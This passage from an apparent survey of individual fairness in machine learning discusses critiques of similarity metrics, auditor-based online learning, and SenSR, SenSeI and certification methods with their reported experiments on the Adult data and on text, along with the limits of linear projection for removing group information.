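Fleisher illustrates this with two universities that both want to admit students who will succeed. The first trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so its metric places a white applicant with 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Each model satisfies individual fairness under a suitable metric, so choosing between them requires a moral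 judgement that neither the word "similar" nor the Lipschitz condition provides. Philosophers have long made the same objection to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which is empty, they argue, until someone specifies what makes cases alike.

Dwork and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because their public metric expresses moral judgements that come from society. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, likewise thinks the definition looks circular unless society can revise the metric.

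A metric can still be useful once people have made those judgements. If a college decides that family wealth should not affect admission, it can use a metric to apply that judgement to every pair of applicants instead of comparing them one by one. Fleisher calls this reply promising. His objection defeats the claim that individual fairness defines fairness, but it does not defeat the public-metric proposal.

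Using the projected metric means taking a moral position. The metric places a Black and a white applicant with otherwise identical records at distance zero, so a college that follows it cannot give one of them extra points. Fleisher criticises the method of Yurochkin and colleagues because a model that must ignore race cannot use race to correct for past disadvantage.

### Binns on individual and group fairness

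Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence on moral judgement. Binns argues that individual and group fairness both depend on what one believes about the causes of differences between groups, although researchers often present them as rival principles that a model has to trade off. In Binns's view, each kind of measure has a version to suit whichever belief one holds.

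| Assumed cause of the difference between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Metric on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric that adjusts records by group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Among people who score 0.7, for example, 70 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women repay.

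In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that women have repaid less often than men. It investigates and finds that clerks gave men more leeway on deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can adjust women's records in the metric or aim for statistical parity. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a woman with a worse record. If the bank finds no unjust causes, it can use unadjusted records or equal calibration. The apparent conflict between individual and group fairness arises when someone compares an individual measure from one row of the table with a group measure from the other.

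Nguyen and colleagues find a similar overlap in American law, reading the Supreme Court's equal protection decisions as promoting both kinds of fairness. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva argues that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to base rate tracking, a group criterion that ties the gap between groups' average scores to the gap in their actual outcomes.

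Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in the sense some judges and legal philosophers mean. Two applicants with the same recorded features get the same score, whatever a person reading their applications might have learned about their circumstances.

He is right that the two families don't rest on opposed principles, but the measures within a row are not interchangeable. Suppose 80 per cent of male applicants and 50 per cent of female applicants would repay, and a model scores every man 0.8 and every woman 0.5. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet a man and a woman with identical records get scores 0.3 apart, which violates individual fairness if the metric compares unadjusted records. The table also leaves out mixed causes. If a college thinks that unfair treatment explains half of a 120-point gap in SAT scores, it can build a metric that adds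 60 points to the lower-scoring group's scores, but neither group measure can incorporate that belief.

The similarity metric in *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for example, has moral assumptions built in. It combines task-relevant features with the effort a person has made, and weights each. Someone has to choose those weights, and Fleisher's last objection is that there is no correct way to weigh some values against each other.

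### Values with no common scale

Fleisher imagines an admissions committee that wants both academic achievement and a caring community. Bridget and Claire each have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320. The committee still cannot choose, and its indecision seems reasonable. If the two applications had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points would have made Claire's the better one. Fleisher concludes that the committee's values have no common measure.

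He then tries to build a metric. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire with 1300, and C⁺ Claire with 1320. Because the committee cannot choose, he sets

d(A, B) = d(A, C) and d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺).

But Claire's second application is clearly better than her first, so

d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C).

No numbers satisfy all three statements.

Fleisher suggests that a ranking with ties and gaps might replace the metric, but it would constrain a model less because it doesn't record how large the differences are. A better reply is to reject the two equations. The Lipschitz condition depends on how differently a college may treat two people, and a committee can decide that without ranking them. The committee may be unable to choose between Bridget and Claire and still agree that they should have about the same chance. It could place Bridget 0.05 from either version of Claire, and the two versions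 0.02 apart. The distances from the ideal applicant could be 0.30 for Bridget, 0.31 for Claire and 0.30 for the improved Claire. These numbers form a consistent metric and reflect everything the committee believes.

The objection therefore shows that the numbers are partly arbitrary, not that a metric is impossible. Nothing in the committee's values favours 0.05 over 0.15, yet the choice affects how far apart the applicants' chances may be.

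An organisation can also keep several standards and obey all of them. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, studies communities that disagree about who is similar and how large a gap is acceptable, and calls combining their rules "a further normative choice". Obeying every rule is always possible, since a model that gives everyone the same score breaks none of them, but it can require much larger changes to the scores. In one example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and also the last two. Another requires this of the middle two. A model can meet either standard by changing each score by at most 1/12, but to meet both it has to change some scores by 1/4. With n people, meeting every standard can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as meeting the most demanding one alone.

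### Learning from an auditor

Some computer scientists avoid writing down a metric by having a person object to particular decisions. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who recognises unfairness but cannot put it in numbers. In each round, a few applicants arrive and the algorithm sets each one's chance of selection. The regulator then names every pair whose chances differ by more than the regulator's unstated metric allows, without saying by how much.

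Gillen and colleagues assume that the hidden distance is a Mahalanobis distance and that an applicant's expected value to the lender is a weighted sum of the features. Their algorithm's total shortfall against the best fair policy then grows roughly with √T over T rounds. The number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most on the order of

k²d² log(d/ε),

where k is the number of applicants per round and d the number of features. For a fixed ε, this limit doesn't grow with T, so large violations eventually stop. But with five applicants, 20 features and ε = 0.05, it is about 60,000 rounds before constants.

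Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, require less of the auditor, who has to name only one unfair pair per round, if there is one. The hidden distance must be non-negative and symmetric, but it may violate the triangle inequality and even change between rounds. If the model gives applicant A a 0.8 chance of acceptance and B a 0.4 chance, and the auditor objects, the algorithm adds many copies of A labelled "refuse" and equally many copies of B labelled "accept" to the training data. An ordinary learning algorithm then brings the two scores closer together.

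Their bounds on lost accuracy and on the number of unfair rounds both grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the share of unfair rounds shrinks towards zero, though this can take a long time. With five applicants per round, a tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000 candidate models, the bound on unfair rounds is higher than the total number of rounds until about round 108,000.

Bechavod and colleagues also added a condition to the fairness guarantee after finding an error in their original proof. In rounds where the auditor finds no violation, the model must not be much more accurate in total than the best rule that is fair in every round. They expect this condition to hold when an accurate rule can also satisfy the auditor, or when applicants are similar from round to round. The condition is less certain to hold when the auditor's demands conflict with accuracy.

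*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends the method to panels whose members disagree. The panel can use any voting rule under which an additional objection never cancels a complaint. Over T rounds, the bound on unfair rounds grows as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 in a million before constants. If the lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid, as most lenders do, the bound grows as T^(5/6), or about 100,000 in a million.

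These methods do without an explicit metric, but a hidden distance remains. Bechavod models each auditor as objecting when a gap exceeds that auditor's own distance for the pair. He proves that a fixed panel's verdict on a given pair always matches that of a single auditor. Under majority voting, that auditor is the one with the middle distance. The resulting distances can be inconsistent even if every judge is consistent:

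| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To avoid complaints, a model must treat A like B and B like C, and therefore A like C, although two of the three judges consider A and C completely different.

Most of Fleisher's objections also still apply. An auditor never complains about a model that gives everyone the same outcome, and he notes that biased auditors are as much of a problem as biased arbiters. Auditors do reduce the problem of values with no common scale, because their answers about different pairs don't have to fit into a single metric. They still have to make moral judgements, but they make them openly, one case at a time.

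*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, uses a definition of fairness that doesn't need a similarity metric. Under maxmin fairness, a lottery over possible selections is fair if nobody's chance can improve without reducing the chance of someone no better off. A college with empty places would fail this test if it rejected everyone. But if 100 people apply for ten places and any ten may fill them, the only fair lottery gives each person a one-in-ten chance, whatever their qualifications. To make qualifications count, the college has to include them in the rules about which selections are possible, and choosing which ones to include takes the same kind of moral judgement as choosing a metric.

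## Does training with a projected metric make models fairer?

A lender that has chosen a projected metric still has to train a model that satisfies it. The easier method is the Project baseline, which removes the sensitive subspace from the data and then trains as usual. SenSR keeps the original features and trains the model to perform well on everyone who is comparable, under the metric, to a person in the data. In the published experiments, SenSR reduces unfairness more than Project does, even on some measures that don't use the metric. It also lowers accuracy, by about four percentage points on the Adult dataset. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small networks.

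### How SenSR trains a model

Yurochkin and colleagues start from an auditor who wants to know whether a model does worse on people comparable to those in the data. In a correspondence study, the auditor edits only the names on résumés. Here the auditor may edit any feature, within a budget of fair distance, and looks for the edits that do the most damage. Write P_n for the original data and P for the edited data. The auditor's problem is to

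maximise the average loss on P, subject to W(P, P_n) ≤ ε.

The loss measures how wrong the model is about each person, commonly as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. W is the Earthmover distance computed with squared fair distances, and ε is the upper limit on W. The auditor may not change anybody's true label, such as whether an applicant repaid. Because ε limits only the average change, the auditor can leave most people unchanged and make larger changes to the few whom the model treats most erratically.

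Searching through all possible edited datasets looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual with the same optimal value and only one unknown number, λ:

minimise over λ ≥ 0: λε + average over i of max over x of [loss(x, y_i) − λ d(x, x_i)²].

Here x_i and y_i are the features and label of person i, and λ sets the penalty per unit of squared fair distance. For a fixed λ, the auditor can treat each person separately, looking for the edit that maximizes the loss minus the penalty. With the right λ, the edits use exactly the budget.

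Suppose everyone's loss rises by 2 per unit in a direction that the metric counts in full, and the budget ε for average squared distance is 0.01. With a penalty of 10 per unit of squared distance, the auditor moves each person by the t that maximises 2t − 10t², which is 0.1. This uses the whole budget and raises the average loss by 0.2. If the loss also rose along a sensitive direction, which the metric ignores, the auditor could move people that way without penalty, as far as the range of the data allows. A model therefore does well against this auditor only if its loss is nearly flat along the sensitive directions and not too steep along the others.

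SenSR trains against the auditor by repeating three steps on small batches of data:

1. Hold the model and λ fixed, and search for each person's worst comparable input by repeatedly nudging the features in the direction that most increases the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance.
2. Raise λ if the average squared distance of these moves exceeds ε, and lower it if the average is below ε.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its loss on the moved people, with their original labels.

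Yurochkin and colleagues borrowed this scheme from adversarial training, which protects models against small malicious changes to their inputs. For the first step, their code searches within the sensitive subspace, where moves count as zero distance, and then continues in all directions. They warn that if the steps within the subspace are too small, training may fail to reduce unfairness. For Adult they set ε to 0.001, which limits the root-mean-square move outside the subspace to about 0.03.

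SenSR compares the model's output for a moved person with the original person's label, whereas the Lipschitz condition compares it with the model's output for the original person. A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but SenSR would reject it because its loss is high. The labels can also conflict. If the Adult data includes a man earning $55,000 and a comparable woman earning $45,000, SenSR pushes the model to predict both a high income and a low income for each of them. The model's predictions fall in between, so SenSR softens a bias in the labels but does not identify which label was unfair.

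### The guarantee and errors in the metric

Suppose there is a true fair metric, and SenSR uses an estimate of it. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − t, an auditor with the true metric can raise the trained model's average loss by at most δ* + 2δ_n. Here δ* is the lowest loss that any available model can achieve against that auditor, and

δ_n ≤ 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + Lδ_cD²/√ε + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

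In this formula, n is the number of training examples, C measures how complicated the models are, L limits how fast the loss changes with fair distance, D is the largest distance between two people, and M is the largest possible loss. δ_c is the error in the metric, which for a Mahalanobis distance is at most the size of the difference between the matrix used and the true one.

Three of the four terms shrink as n grows. The metric term, Lδ_cD²/√ε, shrinks only if the metric improves. With L = 1, D = 5, ε = 0.01 and a matrix error of δ_c = 0.01, it is 2.5, and it appears twice in the guarantee. A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has an average log loss of only 0.69, so a guarantee that allows an increase of 5 is useless. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.001, the term rises to 7.9. These are worst-case figures, and the real damage from a slightly wrong metric could be much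 smaller. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* inserts FACE's error into the same formula, including the bias that more examples cannot remove.

The proof also assumes that, for every model considered, the loss changes by at most L times the fair distance. Under a projected metric, two people who differ only in a sensitive direction are at distance zero, so every model would already need to have the same loss on both. A neural network that uses the gender column violates this for any L. For such networks, the theorem gives a reason to try SenSR but does not guarantee the result, so the evidence that it works is mostly experimental.

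### The Adult experiment

Yurochkin and colleagues trained small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict which of the 45,222 people in Adult earn at least $50,000. They repeated everything on ten random splits, with 80 per cent of people for training and 20 per cent for testing, and reported averages of these measures:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model classifies correctly. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 75 per cent of the time.
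- Spouse consistency uses two copies of each test record, one marked "husband" and the other "wife". It is the share of pairs in which both copies get the same classification.
- Gender-and-race consistency uses four copies, one for each combination of gender and race, and is the share of people whose four copies all get the same classification.
- The gender gap compares how often the model is right about men and women, separately for high and low earners. It is the root mean square of the two differences. If the differences are 0.15 and −0.10, the gap is 0.127. The race gap does the same for white and non-white people.

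The table also includes adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output and trains the first to make that prediction harder. The EXPLORE row comes from *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, which ran SenSR with a fitted metric and copied the other results for comparison.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
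|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9 | .848 | .865 | .179 | .089 |
| Project | 82.7 | .868 | 1.00 | .145 | .064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 | .807 | .841 | .082 | .070 |
| SenSR | 78.9 | .934 | .984 | .068 | .055 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE | 79.4 | .966 | .987 | .065 | .044 |

In a test set of about 9,000 people, changing "husband" to "wife" changes the prediction for about 1,400 people under the baseline, 1,200 under Project and 600 under SenSR.

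Project gets a perfect score on gender-and-race consistency because it deletes both columns, which makes the four copies of each person identical before they reach the model. SenSR keeps the columns and trains the model not to rely on them, but predictions still differ between copies for 1.6 per cent of people. However, Project leaves a gender gap of .145, more than twice SenSR's.

Project treats people at distance zero alike but sets no limit on how sharply outcomes change between people who are merely close. Suppose that after the projection, men still score 0.1 higher than women on average on some combination of the remaining features. If a model's predicted probability rises by 0.2 per unit of that combination, the gap between the groups is 0.02, but with a slope of 2 it grows to 0.2. Project allows both models, while SenSR penalises the steep one because the auditor can raise its loss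 with a tiny move. This agrees with Dwork and colleagues' Earthmover theorem, which for a Lipschitz constant L limits the gap in average scores to L times the distance between the groups. Project reduces the distance, and SenSR also limits L.

A general flattening of the model probably explains much of the improvement in spouse consistency too. Changing a husband into a wife is a big move under the metric. In the earlier example with invented weights, the two were 0.89 apart after the projection, and an average budget of 0.001 would allow that change for only about one person in 800, so SenSR could rarely have trained on it directly.

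SenSR loses 4.0 points of balanced accuracy, which makes the comparison less clear. A model that classified everybody the same way would have perfect consistency and no gaps, but a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. Part of SenSR's advantage might disappear if Project were also made less accurate, for example by limiting the size of its weights until its balanced accuracy fell to 78.9 per cent. Yurochkin and colleagues did not report how this would affect the gaps.

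Adversarial debiasing is the better choice for a lender that cares only about the gender gap, since it achieves most of the reduction while losing 1.4 points of accuracy. But its spouse consistency is lower than the baseline's, so it treats more individuals inconsistently even though it reduces differences between groups.

With EXPLORE, SenSR improves on every measure in the table, though mostly by small amounts. EXPLORE also learned its weights from pairs labelled by income, so this result does not test the projected metric alone. In the row shown, the income model could use gender. When Mukherjee and colleagues withheld it, gender-and-race consistency rose to .993 and spouse consistency fell to .933.

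### Names and restaurants

The name experiment more clearly separates the effect of the metric from that of flattening. Yurochkin and colleagues used their sentiment classifier to score 94 personal names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans. For each name, they subtracted the model's "negative" score from its "positive" score. The race gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the gender gap is the same difference between female and male names.

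Besides names, they tested cuisines. The cuisine gap is the difference between the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust training with ordinary distance | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Project | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
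| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

These scores are log-odds. With a gap of 7.01 centred on zero, one group has a probability of about 0.97 of being positive and the other 0.03. A gap of 1.00 gives 0.62 and 0.38, and a gap of 0.30 gives 0.54 and 0.46.

The second row is a control because it uses the same kind of worst-case training with ordinary distance. This training flattens the model in every direction and reduces the race gap to 3.88, but SenSR with the fair metric reduces it to 0.30 at the same accuracy. Neither flattening alone nor projection alone can therefore explain the result. The Adult comparison has no such control.

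In the last row, an expert supplies the names that should be interchangeable, and the test uses the same 94 names. The race gap falls to 0.11, but the cuisine gap rises from 0.23 to 1.11. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting. The model learned to treat those names alike but learned less about ethnic associations in general. If they had tested only on names, the expert's list would have looked like the better choice. The cuisine test is very small, with only two sentences about restaurants, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

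### SenSeI and language-model embeddings

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, changed what the training penalises. SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance) minimises

average loss + ρ × R,

where R is the largest average difference in outcomes that an auditor can produce by pairing each person with someone else, while keeping the average fair distance within a budget. R compares the model's outputs with each other and ignores the labels, which is closer to what Dwork and colleagues proposed. A lender can also choose ρ to trade accuracy against fairness. On Adult, with ρ at 40, the gender gap fell to .043 and spouse consistency rose to .945. Balanced accuracy fell further than with SenSR, to 76.8 per cent, and gender-and-race consistency was lower, at .963.

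R is still an average, so it protects individuals only loosely. If R is at most 0.02, no more than 10 per cent of people can have a neighbour within the budgeted distance whose outcome differs from their own by 0.2 or more. This bound does not limit how large the difference can be for those 10 per cent.

Yurochkin and Sun also tested both methods on embeddings from BERT, a language model released in 2018. One task was to detect toxic comments. They built a metric from 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "straight". The metric ignores the main directions in which a comment's embedding changes when one of these words replaces another. Each training run used a random 25 of the words, but the test used all 50. Prediction consistency is the share of comments that get the same classification whichever of the 50 words is used.

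| Method | Toxic comments: balanced accuracy | Toxic comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .807 | .621 | .842 | .942 |
| SenSR | .794 | .729 | .842 | .976 |
| SenSeI | .791 | .773 | .843 | .977 |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | .795 | .763 | .841 | .974 |

The other task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography, using a dataset of 400,000 biographies. The comparable versions of a biography differed only in the gender of their pronouns. Training for fairness did not reduce accuracy here, and SenSeI also reduced the root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true positive rates from .120 to .086. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender helped the model avoid misleading links between gender and occupation.

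The last row weakens the case for using a metric on text, because counterfactual logit pairing does almost as well as SenSeI without one. It swaps identity words or pronouns in the training text and penalises any change in the output. On toxic comments, the two methods differ in consistency by .010, much less than the reported variation of more than .04. When someone can write comparable versions of a text directly, training on them may be enough. A metric is more useful for tabular data such as Adult, where it is unclear how a person's record would look if only their gender were different.

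No comparable test on embeddings from the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026 seems to have appeared.

### A statistical test for individual fairness

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, turned the auditor's search into a hypothesis test. For each person in the audit data, the auditor divides the loss after the search by the loss before it, as in Olson and colleagues' audits. If S is the average ratio over n people and V is its standard deviation, the test statistic is

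T = S − 1.645 V/√n.

This is the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. If T exceeds 1.25, the auditor rejects the claim that the model is fair. Maity and colleagues took this threshold from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, under which each group's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. This is only an analogy, because the rule covers selection rates, not losses.

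They tested four models on Adult, ten times each. Reductions is a method that enforces group fairness.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | T, loss ratio | Times rejected | T, error-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .817 | 3.68 | 10 | 2.26 |
| Project | .825 | 1.66 | 9 | 1.80 |
| Reductions | .800 | 5.71 | 10 | 3.28 |
| SenSR | .765 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.08 |

The reductions method almost eliminated the average difference between men's and women's error rates but did worse than the baseline on this test. Maity and colleagues conjecture that the method balances the groups by treating similar members of different groups differently.

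A ratio of losses can exaggerate small changes. If a model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss triples, though few lenders would act differently. The version of the test based on error rates avoids this problem and ranks the four models the same way. It rejected Project in eight of ten runs and never rejected SenSR.

A model can pass the test and still be unfair, because the search stops after a fixed number of steps (500 on the Adult dataset) and may miss a bad case that a longer search would find. Maity and colleagues control the risk of wrongly calling a fair model unfair, but they don't guarantee in general that the test will detect an unfair model.

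The result also depends on the auditor's metric. Maity and colleagues ran a simulation with two features, where they knew which one the metric should ignore, and rotated the ignored direction by 5 and 10 degrees. The test still passed models that ignored the right feature, except those that relied heavily on the legitimate one. It began to reject these because the rotated metric let the auditor change the legitimate feature as well.

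### Certificates

Benussi and colleagues calculate a certificate, which proves that no violation larger than a stated size exists, as a search for violations cannot. It covers every possible pair of people within a given fair distance of each other, including people unlike anyone in the data. To calculate it, they enclose the network's curved functions between straight-line pieces and give the resulting problem to a solver, which returns an upper limit on the difference in outcomes.

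When they trained networks with the sensitive features deleted, the certified limit could already exceed 0.5 for people 0.25 apart. They then used the solver during training to find the worst comparable input for each training example at each step. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified limits were on average 27,739 times smaller than SenSR's and 78,598 times smaller than with deletion. Training took about three hours on average, for networks with at most 64 units per layer. Factors this large arise when the new limits are close to zero, and they are a poor measure of how many people would notice a difference.

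In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) made certificates faster to compute by covering only people like those in the data. They also replaced the region of comparable people around each person with a box that contains it. Standard methods can pass this box through a network in about the time of two ordinary predictions. They trained networks with two layers of 256 units on American census data to predict income, employment and health insurance coverage. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy, then the certified limit on the average difference in outcomes within a fair distance of 0.05. The limit also holds if the population shifts slightly.

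| Training | Income | Employment | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column deleted | .820 / 1.000 | .809 / .999 | .721 / 1.000 |
| SenSR | .782 / .995 | .743 / .639 | .709 / .899 |
| Certified, each person | .771 / .130 | .743 / .178 | .699 / .288 |
| Certified, shifted populations | .725 / .042 | .724 / .067 | .681 / .071 |

For income, SenSR's certified limit is close to 1, the most that two probabilities can differ, so it guarantees almost nothing. SenSR may still treat comparable people much more similarly than that, because the limits are loose for networks that weren't trained to tighten them, and they get looser as networks grow. The employment column is the most informative, because certified training matches SenSR's accuracy there and reduces the limit from .639 to .178.

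The strictest training lowers accuracy on income by 9.5 points compared with deleting the gender column. Part of this drop may come from using boxes to enclose comparable people. If a sensitive direction runs diagonally across several features, the box also contains many people who are not comparable, and training pushes the model to treat them alike too.

### Training and testing with the same metric

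Many of these results use the same kind of metric for training and evaluation. Maity and colleagues built their audit metric by fitting predictors of gender and race and projecting out the predictors' directions, as SenSR does. They used test data and SenSR used training data, but two samples from the same population give similar directions. Benussi and colleagues measured fairness with the same type of Mahalanobis distance that their method and SenSR had used in training.

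Such tests are still worth running because they check whether the training worked and whether its effects carry over to new people. A method can do badly even by its own metric, as SenSR's weak certificates show. But the tests can't detect that a metric ignores the wrong differences between people. If the gender predictor misses a proxy, SenSR leaves it in place, and an auditor using the same predictor won't look for it.

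The same problem appears in recent work with other distances. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who copy the features of similar people whom a model has already accepted. Accounting for this copying during training reduced the share of similar pairs with different decisions from .102 to .051 on a synthetic fraud dataset. Both the training penalty and the final score define "similar" by ordinary distance on standardised features. The result therefore shows that the model is more robust to imitation, but not whether that distance is fair.

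| Evaluation | Link to the training metric |
|---|---|
| Gender-and-race consistency on Adult | The metric ignores both columns by construction |
| Loss-ratio test on Adult | Same recipe, fitted on different people |
| Certificates from Benussi and colleagues | Same type of metric |
| Race gap with expert-chosen names | Same names in training and testing |
| Spouse consistency on Adult | Partial, because the gender predictor can use the same columns |
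| Unseen identity words | Partial, because they resemble the training words |
| Gender and race gaps on Adult | None in the measure itself |
| Restaurant sentences | None in the measure itself |

SenSR beats Project on both gaps and on spouse consistency in the Adult census data, and on the restaurant sentences. This is the best evidence that training with the metric improves fairness by measures other than the metric itself. It comes from one dataset and one small word experiment, both run by the group that invented the method.

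### Measurement and certification since 2025

Recent work has questioned the measures as well as the models. A common one is consistency, which compares each person's score with the average score of their k nearest neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses the unfairness version,

average over i of |f(x_i) − average of f over the k nearest neighbours of x_i|,

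and reports two concerns raised by Waller and colleagues in 2025, that the averaging can hide unfair treatment and that the result is sensitive to the metric. For example, if an applicant scores 0.5 and the five nearest neighbours score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the neighbours' average is 0.5 and the measured unfairness is zero. Yet four of the five neighbours got a score 0.4 away from the applicant's.

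Comparing yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities can hide differences too. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes a person in Adult whose predicted probability was 0.9999. The model made the same decision for all five neighbours, but a measure based on probabilities ranked the case among the most unfair 0.3 per cent. The two measures also disagreed in the other direction, and did so on COMPAS too. Spouse consistency and gender-and-race consistency both compare only decisions, so the Adult results may miss large differences in probability on the same side of the threshold. If a lender set interest rates by predicted risk, those differences would affect the rates its customers pay.

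*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that inconsistent treatment of individuals is still reported in real deployments, even where aggregate measures look acceptable. Research on certification has also continued. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) build a formal guarantee of individual fairness into a neural network's training instead of checking the network afterwards. Such a guarantee removes doubt about whether a model obeys its metric, so the choice of metric matters more.

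Olson and colleagues (2026) came closest to a recent test of this whole approach when they trained networks with SenSeI, but they used metrics learned from simulated experts rather than projected ones and did not report accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between Project and SenSR on newer data with an independent measure of fairness.

### An experiment with an independent yardstick

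Such a comparison would need to separate the metric's contribution from the effects of flattening and lost accuracy. Researchers could train five models on the same lending data:

- an ordinary model;
- Project;
- robust training with ordinary distance;
- SenSR with the projected metric;
- SenSR with the same number of randomly chosen directions in place of the sensitive ones.

They should tune all five to the same balanced accuracy, and repeat the comparison at several levels.

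People who had no part in building the metric should write the test cases. A panel of loan officers and rejected applicants could take 1,000 real applications and write a counterpart to each that deserves the same decision but differs in gender or race and in associated details, such as a job title or a career break. The panel should also write pairs that deserve different decisions, so that a model can't score well by treating everyone alike. The researchers would then report how often each model's decisions differ within the matched pairs, along with the average and largest differences in predicted probability.

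A thousand pairs would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one on Adult, where switching "husband" and "wife" changed 13.2 per cent of Project's predictions and 6.6 per cent of SenSR's, because the standard error for each figure would be about 1 percentage point. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with written job applications and embeddings from a current language model, adding counterfactual logit pairing as a sixth method.

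If the model trained using SenSR with the projected metric treated the matched pairs alike more often than every other model did, the improvement would be due to the metric. If random directions worked just as well, the benefit would come from flattening itself rather than from the choice of directions, and a lender could skip the work of finding sensitive ones. If SenSR was fairer only when the researchers measured fairness with the projected metric, the published audits would have overstated its benefits.

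## Does a linear projection remove the traces of group membership?

A linear projection can remove every trace of group membership that a linear predictor could use, if it removes the right direction. The direction found by logistic regression is usually slightly wrong. Even after a correct projection, nonlinear predictors can often recover the group. A metric can retain some traces and still be fair, but the projected metric probably retains some that make it unfair.

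### What one projection leaves behind

Suppose two groups have two normally distributed features, with a mean difference of (1, 1) between the groups. Within each group, the features are independent and have variances of 1 and 4. A logistic regression then weights each feature by its mean difference divided by its variance, so the weights are proportional to (1, 0.25).

Projecting out (1, 0.25) leaves only the perpendicular unit direction, (−0.24, 0.97). Along it, the group averages still differ by 0.73 and the standard deviation within each group is 1.96, so the groups are 0.37 standard deviations apart. The AUC of the best linear score (the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair with one person from each group) falls from 0.79 before the projection to 0.60 after it. Removing all traces of group membership would have lowered it to 0.50.

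The projection leaves traces of group membership because it removes the direction that best predicts the group, which differs from the direction between the two groups' averages. Removing the direction between the averages, (1, 1), would leave the direction (1, −1), along which the two groups have the same distribution.

Two people who differ by exactly the mean difference between the groups are still 0.73 apart when the metric ignores (1, 0.25). The Earthmover distance between the groups is also 0.73, so by Dwork and colleagues' theorem, an individually fair model (with L = 1) may give the groups average outcomes that differ by up to 0.73. A metric that ignored (1, 1) would reduce this limit to zero.

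Standardising the features would nearly solve the problem in this example. With groups of equal size, the AUC after the projection would be 0.52. But standardising doesn't help with correlated features. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 within each group and a correlation of 0.8, and the averages differ by (1, 0.5). The regression's direction is (2, −1), and projecting it out reduces the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.69.

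Many columns in the Adult data are correlated. The penalty on long weight vectors may help a little, because a strong penalty pulls the regression's direction towards the difference between the group means. Yurochkin and colleagues did not report how well a new regression could predict gender after their projection, although this would be easy to check.

### Removing every linear trace

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with the leftovers by repeating the projection:

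1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group.
2. Project its weight vector out of the data.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

For two groups, each round adds one direction to the sensitive subspace, orthogonal to the earlier ones. The matrix A in the projected metric would have columns w₁, w₂, w₃, … in place of the single w_g.

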